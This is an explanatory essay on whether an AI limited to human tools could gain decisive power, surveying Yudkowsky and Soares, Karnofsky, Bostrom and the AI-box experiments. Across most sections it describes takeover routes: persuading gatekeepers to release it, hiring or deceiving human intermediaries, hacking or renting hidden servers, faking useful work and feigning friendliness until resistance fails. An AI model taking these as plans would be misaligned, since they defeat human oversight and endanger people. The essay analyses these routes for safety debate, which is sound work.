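# Could an AI limited to human tools still gain outsized power?

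## What it means to confine an AI to human tools

Human tools are the channels people already use to act at a distance: text, software, online accounts, money, hired labour and networked machines. An AI is a program running on computers, so it can affect the world outside them only through such channels. For more than thirty years, writers on AI safety (the study of how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it) have disagreed about how much a very capable AI could achieve that way. Some expect it could reshape events or even take control of them, while others think intelligence achieves little without authority, money and equipment.

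They disagree about whether an AI limited to human tools could have outsized effects, meaning changes in the world far larger than one would expect from its starting resources. They often have in mind a superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, though some arguments require only an AI about as able as a skilled person. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to make a dangerous system safe by cutting it off from the physical world, and to any company deciding how much money an AI may spend on its behalf.

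### Limited access and limited technology

People who object that an AI "only has a computer" may mean that its access is limited. It has no body or laboratory, only a screen and perhaps a network, so it must get people or other people's machines to do anything physical. Or they may mean that its technology is limited to what humans could already build. People often raise the two limits together, but an argument against one can fail to address the other.

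In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, an AI solves a hard problem in biochemistry, e-mails orders to commercial laboratories, finds a person to carry out the physical steps, and ends up with molecular nanotechnology. The AI stays within the limit on access, since every stage but the last runs through ordinary commerce, but it breaks the limit on technology because no engineer can make the end product. The objection that the AI has no hands therefore misses the story's weak point, which is the nanotechnology. Dismissing nanotechnology as a fantasy still leaves open how much an AI could get done by e-mail.

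In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), Katja Grace repeated that story on the forum LessWrong on MIRI's behalf and asked readers for others. She wanted routes that would take an AI from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability. The routes had to be plausible with technology that normal scientists would expect within fifteen years, by 2029, which mostly ruled out advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers.

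More than a hundred comments followed, and they show how hard it is to define the limit on technology. One sceptic answered with a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, takes over the accounts of every large company and so comes to rule the world. Anyone who owned a modern computer in 1920 could have dominated the market for arithmetic, so the AI's power in the story comes from its hardware rather than its intelligence. A scenario is evidence about intelligence only if people with the same equipment could not have done the same.

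Another commenter proposed a rule: give the AI every skill any human has ever had, let it work without error or fatigue, and let it do any number of things at once, provided that each is something a person could plausibly do. The rule allows ten thousand brilliant physicists working on ten thousand problems, but not a single super-physicist who gains strange powers by discovering new laws of nature. But the commenter noted that the rule hardly constrains persuasion. People have founded secret societies, paid followers and played them off against one another, so each step in building a devoted organisation passes the test, yet the commenter thought the whole plan seemed about as magical as nanotechnology. A limit on technology rules out devices but still allows new combinations of permitted steps, and the two sides disagree about how much an AI could gain from these.

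*Resources for Chapter 6*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also separates the two limits. Its list of topics covered in the book has one entry for the worry that an AI is stuck inside a computer and another for the worry about impossible science-fiction technology. Gaining outsized power is hardest for an AI when both limits apply. Even then, an AI that earns money can pay to use a laboratory, which loosens the limit on access, while the limit on technology stays fixed by assumption.

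### Three grades of access

"Limited access" covers very different situations, and as the debate has gone on its participants have tended to assume wider and wider ones.

In the narrowest form of confinement, the AI produces text and one person reads it. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could safely examine the output of superhuman machines by confining them physically or binding them with rules. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought physical confinement hopeless. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Speed would give the prisoner ages to polish each message, but it would help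 less than Vinge supposed because the masters would read no faster. At a million to one, ten years inside the house last about five minutes outside, barely enough for the masters to read a page or two.

Yudkowsky tested the thought experiment twice in 2002. He played the AI, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could talk its way out played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They met in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the March test and $20 in the July test. He ruled out real bribes and verbal tricks, so that the AI could get out only if the gatekeeper chose to release it. Both gatekeepers did, and Yudkowsky has refused to explain how he persuaded them.

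He describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair, because two volunteers with almost nothing at stake, required to keep talking and unable to consult a colleague, are a poor model of a guarded laboratory. In other respects the test was harder for the AI than a real case would be, because a human stood in for a superhuman mind and the rules barred bribes and tricks, which a real system could try. The tests do undermine the gatekeeper's confidence that he could always just say no.

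Grace's request assumed a wider grade, in which the AI has an internet-connected computer. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, write that this "isn't much of a limitation", since an AI online can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It would rely on human intermediaries to carry out physical or institutional steps, knowingly or not. It could pay, trick or threaten them, or simply ask. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that someone can direct others from a distance, but a jailed boss usually has an organisation and a reputation from before the arrest, and an AI starting from nothing would have to build both.

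The widest grade of access covers accounts, budgets, staff and machines that an employer hands over. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes this access in his definition of "powerful AI", a system with every interface available to a human working virtually. It has no body, but it can give people directions, order materials, direct experiments and run existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei argues that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met, in reply to the objection that such a system could not take control without a physical presence. Holden Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), expects companies to grant this sort of access without being tricked by the AI, because it is profitable. He expects AIs to take part in high-level business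 decisions and operate fleets of vehicles and robots.

Delegated access is limited by the role it comes with, however. In the discussion under Grace's request, one reader asked whether an AI chief executive would really control a corporation or would only have the freedom that goes with the role. It could negotiate a merger but could not hire a team of scientists and tell them to start making nerve gas. An AI at this grade has to deal with auditors, boards and subordinates who know what the job permits, though it doesn't need to talk its way out of a box.

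### From a local effect to decisive strategic advantage

The 2014 project never quite settled how much power an AI would have to gain. The request's title refers to takeover, while its text refers to command of substantial physical resources. In *Project guide*, their instructions for researchers, Grace and Luke Muehlhauser ask how an AI might gain "influence over world affairs". A lobbyist has influence over world affairs, and a mining company commands substantial physical resources, but neither has taken over anything. Grace and Muehlhauser hoped that a list of concrete routes would help people block them, and they told researchers to check that no suggestion was too hazardous to publish.

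The least demanding outcome on this scale is a large local effect. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A little text drew a large crowd, but the effect lasted only an evening. Damage can also be local. One of Grace's commenters observed that Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, gave the attackers no power to run Iran's nuclear programme for their own purposes.

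A higher level of power is lasting wealth or influence, which an AI would have to defend against competitors, regulators and courts. Running a business well could be enough to gain it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI Impacts treats the gradual build-up of power and resources as one way for AI systems to end up in control of the future, distinct from the rapid destruction of humanity. People can easily underestimate how far lasting wealth or influence is from taking over the world. Another of Grace's commenters conservatively defined taking over the world as capturing a quarter of the world's yearly output, and put the total output at $85 trillion. The commenter estimated that an AI that won the whole market in high-speed share trading would make a billion or two dollars a year. That is an outsized effect by any ordinary standard, but the AI would have to multiply its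 income ten or twenty thousand times to meet the definition.

The highest level is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all opposition and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) require that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise requires that the leader can maintain or widen its lead indefinitely. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

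Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States acquires powerful AI before its rivals, and they think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible even then. The state would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and a series of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. If a government with an army and a nuclear arsenal might fail at this, an AI that starts with a network connection has further to go. The parallel is imperfect because retaliation deters governments by threatening cities they value, while an AI might care only about its hardware and power supply.

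Mass destruction is hard to place on the scale because domination requires more than the ability to destroy. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, so proving that an AI could not rule the world does not prove that it is safe.

Evidence that an AI can achieve one of these outcomes is not evidence that it can overcome the added difficulty of the next. Nobody was trying to prevent the Halloween parade, for example, so it did not test whether an AI could overcome opposition. If someone gives an AI a 50 per cent chance of a large local effect, a 10 per cent chance of turning that into lasting wealth, and a 10 per cent chance of turning lasting wealth into a decisive strategic advantage (all invented figures), the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or half of one per cent. If the local effect then happens, the overall chance doubles to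 one per cent, but the two remaining steps are as doubtful as before. A person who expects an AI to skip the middle step and win by a single hidden action will reject this calculation, but the parade is not evidence for that either.

### The 2025 book and three positions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, partly by means that no human can anticipate. Sable, the AI in their illustrative story, starts with stolen software and access to other people's laboratories and ends with microscopic self-replicating factories, so the book as a whole does not limit its AI to human technology. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could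 strengthen many of the obstacles Sable gets past.

This history has produced three positions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever enough AI would need little more than a connection to the outside world, and perhaps a few human assistants, to gain outsized power. Karnofsky argues that superhuman cleverness isn't necessary, because a vast number of AIs with roughly human skills, working together remotely, could come to outnumber humanity and have more resources. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to cooperate, and that the skills AI companies now train into their systems have no strong connection with power.

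## The case that a clever enough AI would need nothing more

Yudkowsky and Soares think the channels open to an AI matter far less than how well it uses them. Yudkowsky worked out much of the reasoning in essays and reference articles long before the 2025 book. In its strongest form the case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and it can get people to do the rest.
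2. Those channels lead to minds, software, markets and institutions, where people can neither search through all the good strategies nor prove that a given outcome is out of reach.
3. An AI much better than people at predicting and steering events would find effective strategies there that people have missed, including some they would not recognise as effective if they saw them.
4. When one side in a contest is much more capable than the other, it usually wins, even if nobody on the weaker side can say how.
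5. A superintelligence would be much more capable than humanity in this sense, and no hidden weakness, such as a lack of creativity, would cancel its advantages.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence starting with only human tools would probably get its way against human opposition, though nobody can specify beforehand how.

The words "at first" matter because the book does not limit its AI to human technology, and the conclusion is harder to reach with that limit. The conclusion is also only about what an AI could do, not whether it would want to.

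The third premise draws on the book's definition of intelligence as "predicting" and "steering", which a hostile review, *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, finds unsatisfying. Predicting means working out what will happen, and steering means choosing actions that lead to a desired result. If "more capable" simply meant better at getting results in the AI's actual circumstances, the fourth premise would be true by definition, and we could not use it to learn what a program with an e-mail account can do. The argument is informative only if steering is a general skill that an agent can carry over from some settings to others.

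### From tic-tac-toe to chess in the real world

The second premise depends on the idea of a domain that is rich relative to human intelligence. Such a domain has too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for people to find all the best ones. People also can't use what they know about how it works to set firm limits on what a player could achieve in it.

Tic-tac-toe on paper fails both conditions. It has only a few thousand positions, and anyone can learn to play it perfectly. Against someone who has, no opponent can do better than draw, however intelligent.

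In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense to a beginner. Chess has more possible games than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody can search them all, and the beginner cannot predict the program's moves. But the program is uncontainable only on the board, since the beginner knows it will not knock the pieces over.

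A chess player in the real world has many more options. The player could choose an objectively weaker move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, or could annoy the opponent into a lapse of memory. A bribe of sweets or a promise to lose future games might work. The player could also drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, pay the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Most of these options take no skill at chess. The rules forbid most of them but cannot physically prevent them, and nobody could list every option.

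Yudkowsky argues that even tic-tac-toe is rich in possible strategies when played in the real world. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio to get onto the internet, then offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. He therefore considers real-world tic-tac-toe richer than the abstract game of Go, and the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole richer still. Human tools give an AI access to those last three.

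The radio has a real precedent. In a well-known experiment, engineers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. This took no great intelligence. Yudkowsky rightly concludes that a system can be unpredictable because it searches where people seldom look, even if it is less capable than they are overall. A surprising result therefore doesn't, by itself, show superior ability.

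According to the argument from unimagined strategies, the space of possible strategies is so large that a more inventive mind would find winning methods that people cannot list in advance. Suppose a security team lists every way it can think of for an AI to obtain money or allies, and blocks them all. In a rich domain, the list covers a small part of what is possible, and the AI has every reason to look at the rest. Yudkowsky warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a superintelligence would seek out causal pathways to its goals other than the ones its makers had in mind. Critics dispute whether a set of strategies must contain a winning one just because it is too large to search.

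Yudkowsky accepts that some domains have firm limits. Chemists know enough about reactions to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He states the general claim about richness as a probability, proposing that people give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are about as simple as those of a machine that only reports which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. That risk would be intolerable to an engineer designing a containment system, but it is a modest forecast, since an AI whose options nobody can list might still lose.

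### The judge from the 10th century

Suppose someone in the 10th century has to judge proposals for cooling a house. One is to build the house somewhere cooler, and another is to divert a stream through the living room. The judge can see why both might work.

Then someone hands the judge the plans for an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats up and releases heat outdoors. The gas then expands, cools and absorbs heat from the room. The judge does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor. The plans show a box of pipes, and the judge has no reason to prefer it to the stream. Thinking harder would not help, because even if the judge had drawn the same plans by luck, they would still look useless.

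Yudkowsky, who sets one version of the story in the 11th century, calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts people don't know to form strategies they would not recognise in advance as successful. Chess on the board lacks this feature. A sacrifice may baffle a beginner, but every relevant fact is in the rulebook, and a teacher can show line by line why it wins. The judge could not check the air conditioner that way without first learning some physics.

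The story matters for a common safety proposal, in which people read an AI's plans and approve only the harmless ones. If a plan depends on a fact the reviewers don't know, they can read every line and still miss what it will do. Yudkowsky's supporters also argue from history that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know everything relevant. People of the 10th century had the same kind of brain as people of the 20th, yet they could not have anticipated the later century.

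The air conditioner story is somewhat weaker for an AI confined to human tools, because an air conditioner is a new device and a limit on technology would rule it out. The AI might still use unknown facts about people and software. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the weaknesses found in it have often been surprising, so it is a natural place to expect strong uncontainability, even from an AI that can only send messages.

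It is also unclear how wide the gap between a superintelligence and people would be. The judge could understand the machine after learning the physics, but a chimpanzee never could. If the gap were like the one between the 20th century and the 10th, the superintelligence could explain its methods afterwards, and investigators could learn from a failed attempt. If it were like the one between people and chimpanzees, people might watch a method work and still not understand it.

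### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky also supports the fourth premise with an argument about prediction. He thinks people can say something about how a conflict with a superintelligence would end even if nobody can foresee what it would do.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them, but he still expects Kasparov to win. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport, because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

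One reader of the essay found this unremarkable, pointing out that if you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The comparison makes the reasoning less mysterious. It also shows a condition that is easy to overlook, since the prediction holds only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes the point more exact with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose you play Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how probable you think each legal move is. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5 per cent. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your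 forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

When RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered and you expect to win sooner, but an unlikely move from Deep Blue makes your prospects worse, because the program has probably found something you missed. Your beliefs about the game therefore include more than your beliefs about individual moves. You also know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they tend to lead to wins, though you lack the computing power to work out what that implies for every possible continuation.

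In a commentary that the Future of Life Institute published on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, the same reasoning applies to professional players who thought the program was making mistakes. AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but professionals could not identify its errors, so when it played a different move from the one they preferred, they should have concluded that they had misjudged the position.

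The argument that a smarter opponent will win by moves we can't predict requires already knowing which opponent is stronger. Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises* that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes of losing. A reader replied that a random player's moves are just as surprising, but each one makes you more confident of winning. People know from Deep Blue's results that it is strong. The argument also requires a game with room for superior play, and Arbital notes that it may fail in a domain simple and closed enough for people to already know the best strategy. So the forecast that a superintelligence would win depends on the claim that the real world is complex enough to allow better strategies than people know.

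In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the reasoning to humanity as a whole. They argue that just as people lose at chess to Stockfish, a leading chess program, humanity would lose to an AI that was more competent at everything. Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, lists whether the AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open, because no AI has a record of beating humanity comparable to Stockfish's long record of beating people at chess.

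### Imagining oneself in the AI's place

Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler reply to people who call an AI boxed in, and it does not require a superintelligence. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they blame "a failure of imagination", writing that sceptics do not picture the AI being even as resourceful as they would be in its position. Most people who could act only through a laptop but badly needed something done in another city would think within a minute or two of hiring someone. Yet some of them picture an AI in the same situation as helpless.

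That is why Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI confined to an internet connection would be only slightly limited and would easily find people willing to act for it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's own researchers. The episode shows that a chatbot can win strong loyalty from many people without trying to recruit them, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could do if it tried. But those users were asking for a product they enjoyed, and none of them had to take a serious risk on the model's behalf.

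They make a similar argument about robots. Poor software limits today's robots more than poor hardware does, they write, so a smart enough AI could make better use of the robots that already exist. It could gain control of them by hacking or by deceiving their operators, or AI companies might willingly put it in charge of whole fleets. The longer such an AI takes to arrive, the more robots there will be for it to use.

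The blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks events have made much of this argument unnecessary. He recalls that around 2005, critics insisted nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI onto the internet or near a factory, and people usually replied by describing ingenious hacks that might get it out anyway. He now thinks the only reasonable answer is "lol", because investors will compete to build automated factories for it. This answers the objection about access, but it also makes ingenuity less important, since an AI that people invite into a factory doesn't have to outwit them to get in.

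The book also has a parable for readers who think that a mind can do little without the right body. Gods compete to have their favourite species dominate the Earth, and one of them bets on an ape with no claws, armour or poison. The ape-god predicts that its creatures will walk on the Moon. The redwood-god cannot see how the ape's metabolism would produce rocket fuel, and objects that "you can't just think your way into orbit". It has considered only the ape's organs and overlooked what apes might learn to build. The parable is weaker as evidence about a single AI, because reaching the Moon took the ape-god's species two million years and the accumulated work of a great many people.

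### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

The fifth premise needs an account of what "more capable" would mean. Bostrom thinks that humans owe their dominant position to distinctive capabilities of the human brain. He compares humanity's prospects under a superintelligence with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He identifies six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, summarises them.

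| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support and influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
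| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over |

An AI could use most of these with human tools alone. Technology research is the clearest exception, because its purpose is to go beyond what people can already build.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any individual would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security engineers could match it together. Scoring above every human expert on a test therefore falls far short of a superpower. But an AI might need only one superpower to begin with. A system with outstanding skill at AI research, for instance, could use it to give itself the social skills it lacked.

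In one scenario Bostrom describes, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself and gradually comes to contribute more to its own progress than they do. It acquires any superpowers it lacks, makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only when opposition can no longer stop it. He also argues that a patient, united actor with no opponents would apparently need very little ability to take over much of the accessible universe, since human intelligence would be enough. So in his view, the AI would need superpowers mainly because people would be trying to stop it.

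The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputes the starting point. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous increase in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no dominion.

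A similar argument assumes no superhuman ability. A reader of the 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* remarked that a person with one extreme skill is already at the edge of what seems normal. An AI might have all such skills and use each of them in many places at once. The reader concluded that anyone who doubts that AI could become immensely powerful must believe that it can never acquire some human ability. This argument holds only if power consists of abilities, which Patel denies.

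### Can a machine be inventive?

If machines could only repeat what people had taught them, the third premise would fail, and an AI would be limited to strategies its opponents already knew. This objection dates back to at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretension to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

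Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took Lovelace's objection to mean that machines can never surprise anyone, and replied that they often surprised him. He also suggested that machines able to learn might escape the objection. *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017) criticises his first reply for counting only trivial surprises, which arise when a person miscalculates what a machine will do. Lovelace had asked whether a machine could originate something, as a commentary from the University of Birmingham also stresses, and a person's miscalculation has no bearing on that.

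The criticism of Turing seems right, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only a machine that finds working methods its opponents have not foreseen, not one that originates things in Lovelace's full sense. *Lawful Intelligence*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor, treats creativity and "outside-the-box thinking" as no less lawful than other reasoning. Most unexpected answers are useless, so a creative answer must be good as well as unexpected. On this view, being inventive means searching well in places that others neglect, and programs can search.

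*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes a system that learned to compose puzzles by trial and error, with rewards for puzzles that were realistic, varied and counter-intuitive and had a unique solution. People had chosen these criteria, so the system did not set its own aim. The training raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, slightly above the 2.1 per cent in an existing collection. Human experts rated the system's puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than composed puzzles from books, and almost as good as classic compositions. In 2026, AI systems went much further by solving famous open problems in mathematics.

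In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, another page of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the objection comes from storytelling. If dodos had made films about humans arriving on Mauritius, they suggest, the humans would have had some fatal weakness to offset their guns, perhaps an existential despair that struck just as the birds counter-attacked. The real humans had no such weakness. An army with machine guns usually beats one without, and people remember the exceptions because they make better stories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AIs that can copy themselves thousands of times and think ten thousand times faster than a person. However, the people who landed on Mauritius brought their guns and steel with them, while an AI limited to human tools would first have to obtain its own equipment.

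## The case that numbers and speed suffice without cleverness

Karnofsky's argument assumes a very large number of AIs with roughly human skills, not superhuman cleverness. In his Cold Takes essay, he asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people should worry about these humans, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs without bodies.

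Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would want to do this. He simply supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. The argument then has five steps:

1. A company develops an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it can run hundreds of millions of copies.
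3. The copies earn money to pay for more computers, and they find ways to run on less computing power. Their number grows into the billions, and their economy comes to rival the human one.
4. They obtain property where nobody can switch them off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters".
5. From there they gather enough equipment, allies and control over other people's computers to overpower everyone else.

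The fourth step addresses the objection that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent buildings and servers in the allies' names. The authorities would find this headquarters hard to detect because it would officially belong to a person. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's machines and fake signs of useful work. He expects most of them to behave well until a joint attempt has a real chance of succeeding, much as a population on the verge of revolution avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government.

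Every step up to this point uses human tools. It is less clear whether the last step does, because Karnofsky's examples include hacked computers and existing drones but also newly invented weapons, which the limit on technology rules out.

Karnofsky doesn't think keeping AI scarce would make people safe, either. Most of the world's computers would then be available to an escaped AI. It could hack or rent a few servers, make copies of itself and use their earnings to rent more, while appearing to outsiders to be a group of people running a trading business.

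### How many copies?

Karnofsky took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is then:

training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

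Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. That number is 6 per cent of the five billion people Karnofsky counts as working-age.

In some ways this is an underestimate. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 320 million copies working at a human pace would do the work of 1.4 billion employees. The estimate also assumes that running the copies uses only as much computing as training did. If training took three months and the company then used the same machines for a full year, it could run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

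The result depends heavily on the two main inputs, however, and both look different in 2026.

| Assumptions | Training operations | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| The same, with the central running cost from Cotra's report | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| A very large training run in 2026 | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |
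| The 2026 run, with a model that is cheaper to run | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ | 3.2 million |

The figure of 10²⁷ is a round assumption about the largest current systems. The smaller figure for running a model comes from a rule of thumb that a language model performs about two operations per active parameter (a learned number used in the calculation) for each token (a fragment of a word) it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10¹³ operations per second. Real systems waste some of their capacity, so the actual number of copies would be lower.

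Training runs are also growing faster than Karnofsky assumed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power used in the largest runs has risen about fourfold a year for a decade. Starting from 10²⁷ in 2026, that rate would reach 10³⁰ in about 2031. The study also conservatively estimates that the world's "effective" computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, grows tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, ten billion copies of an AI could run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, so fewer copies could run.

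A few hundred thousand skilled workers is about the staff of a very large company, and no company of that size could overthrow the world's governments. At the lower end of the table, the argument therefore depends less on the initial number of copies than on the growth that follows. The tenfold yearly rate is the product, rounded down, of three trends: cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), more spending on it (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). AIs might improve the algorithms by themselves, but for cheaper hardware and more spending they would, for now, need people to run chip factories and invest money.

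The company could also use its computing power to run copies faster. If the hardware allowed it, 32 million copies could run at ten times the ordinary pace instead of 320 million at the ordinary pace. The extra speed helps most with work an AI can finish alone, such as converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, an example Genewein and colleagues mention. It helps much less when each step has to wait for a supplier to answer an e-mail.

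### A plan with no surprises

In 2023 a blogger tried to find out why people doubt that a hostile superintelligence would win, and removed from the scenario everything that might look like magic. The AI has every skill that any human has displayed on the internet. It thinks much faster than people and can copy itself, but it can't make itself more intelligent. Nanotechnology, mind control and new chip designs are impossible. It has to follow a simple plan that people can understand: earn money, pay people to do things, stop rival superintelligences from emerging, gather power, survive any attempt to shut it down, take control through its human followers, automate the infrastructure it needs and then kill everyone.

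The blogger thought humanity would obviously lose even so, but in a series of Twitter polls on the plan, only about 34 per cent of respondents thought the AI would probably succeed overall, and 49 per cent thought it would not. Respondents objected most to the step of stopping rivals, which the blogger accepted was the hard part because other superintelligences could fight back on equal terms. About 30 per cent of respondents seem to have doubted nearly every later step as well. They probably rejected the premise that the AI was so capable, rather than any particular part of the plan.

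Automating the infrastructure doesn't fully fit the plan's limit on technology, because no existing robots can replace the people who run mines, power stations and chip factories. The blogger called this step trivial for an AI that already controlled the world, but conceded that it might fail if the rules forbade anything new. Under a strict reading they do, so the AI could perhaps rule people but would still need them to run the infrastructure.

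Anyone making this case must also explain why, if an understandable plan would work, people have not already carried it out. The blogger answered that human conspirators have little time, coordinate badly and fear retaliation, but admitted that this did not fully explain why people so rarely exploit the modern world's weaknesses. One reader replied that a theory with such a gap should not inspire much confidence. Another filled part of the gap by pointing out that ambitious people have one body and 24 hours in a day, get ill, are tempted to spend their gains, and have allies who betray them. Copies of an AI would escape most of these problems, but they would avoid betrayal only if they really shared an aim.

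### One skilled person at a computer

An entrant in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk made a smaller version of the argument. The entrant pointed out that every government, company and skyscraper exists because one person or a small group decided it should. The entrant asked readers to consider how much one smart human could do with an internet-connected computer on a planet full of advanced industry, and then to imagine an AI that worked ten times as fast as a top criminal hacker and did ten times as many things at once. Such an AI, the entrant thought, could probably bring down most critical infrastructure.

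The comparison undermines the idea that a computer is a weak starting point, since companies and political movements have begun with little more. But it includes only people who succeeded. Billions of people have a connected computer, many of them are clever, and hardly any have reshaped the world. Ten times the speed and ten times the parallelism also amount to roughly a hundred excellent hackers. A group like that could do terrible damage, but bringing down the power grid would also cut power to its own computers.

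### What has to be true instead

Karnofsky's argument makes its own assumptions, but it does not depend on the argument from unimagined strategies. It relies on things people already do, such as earning money, renting servers and hiring staff.

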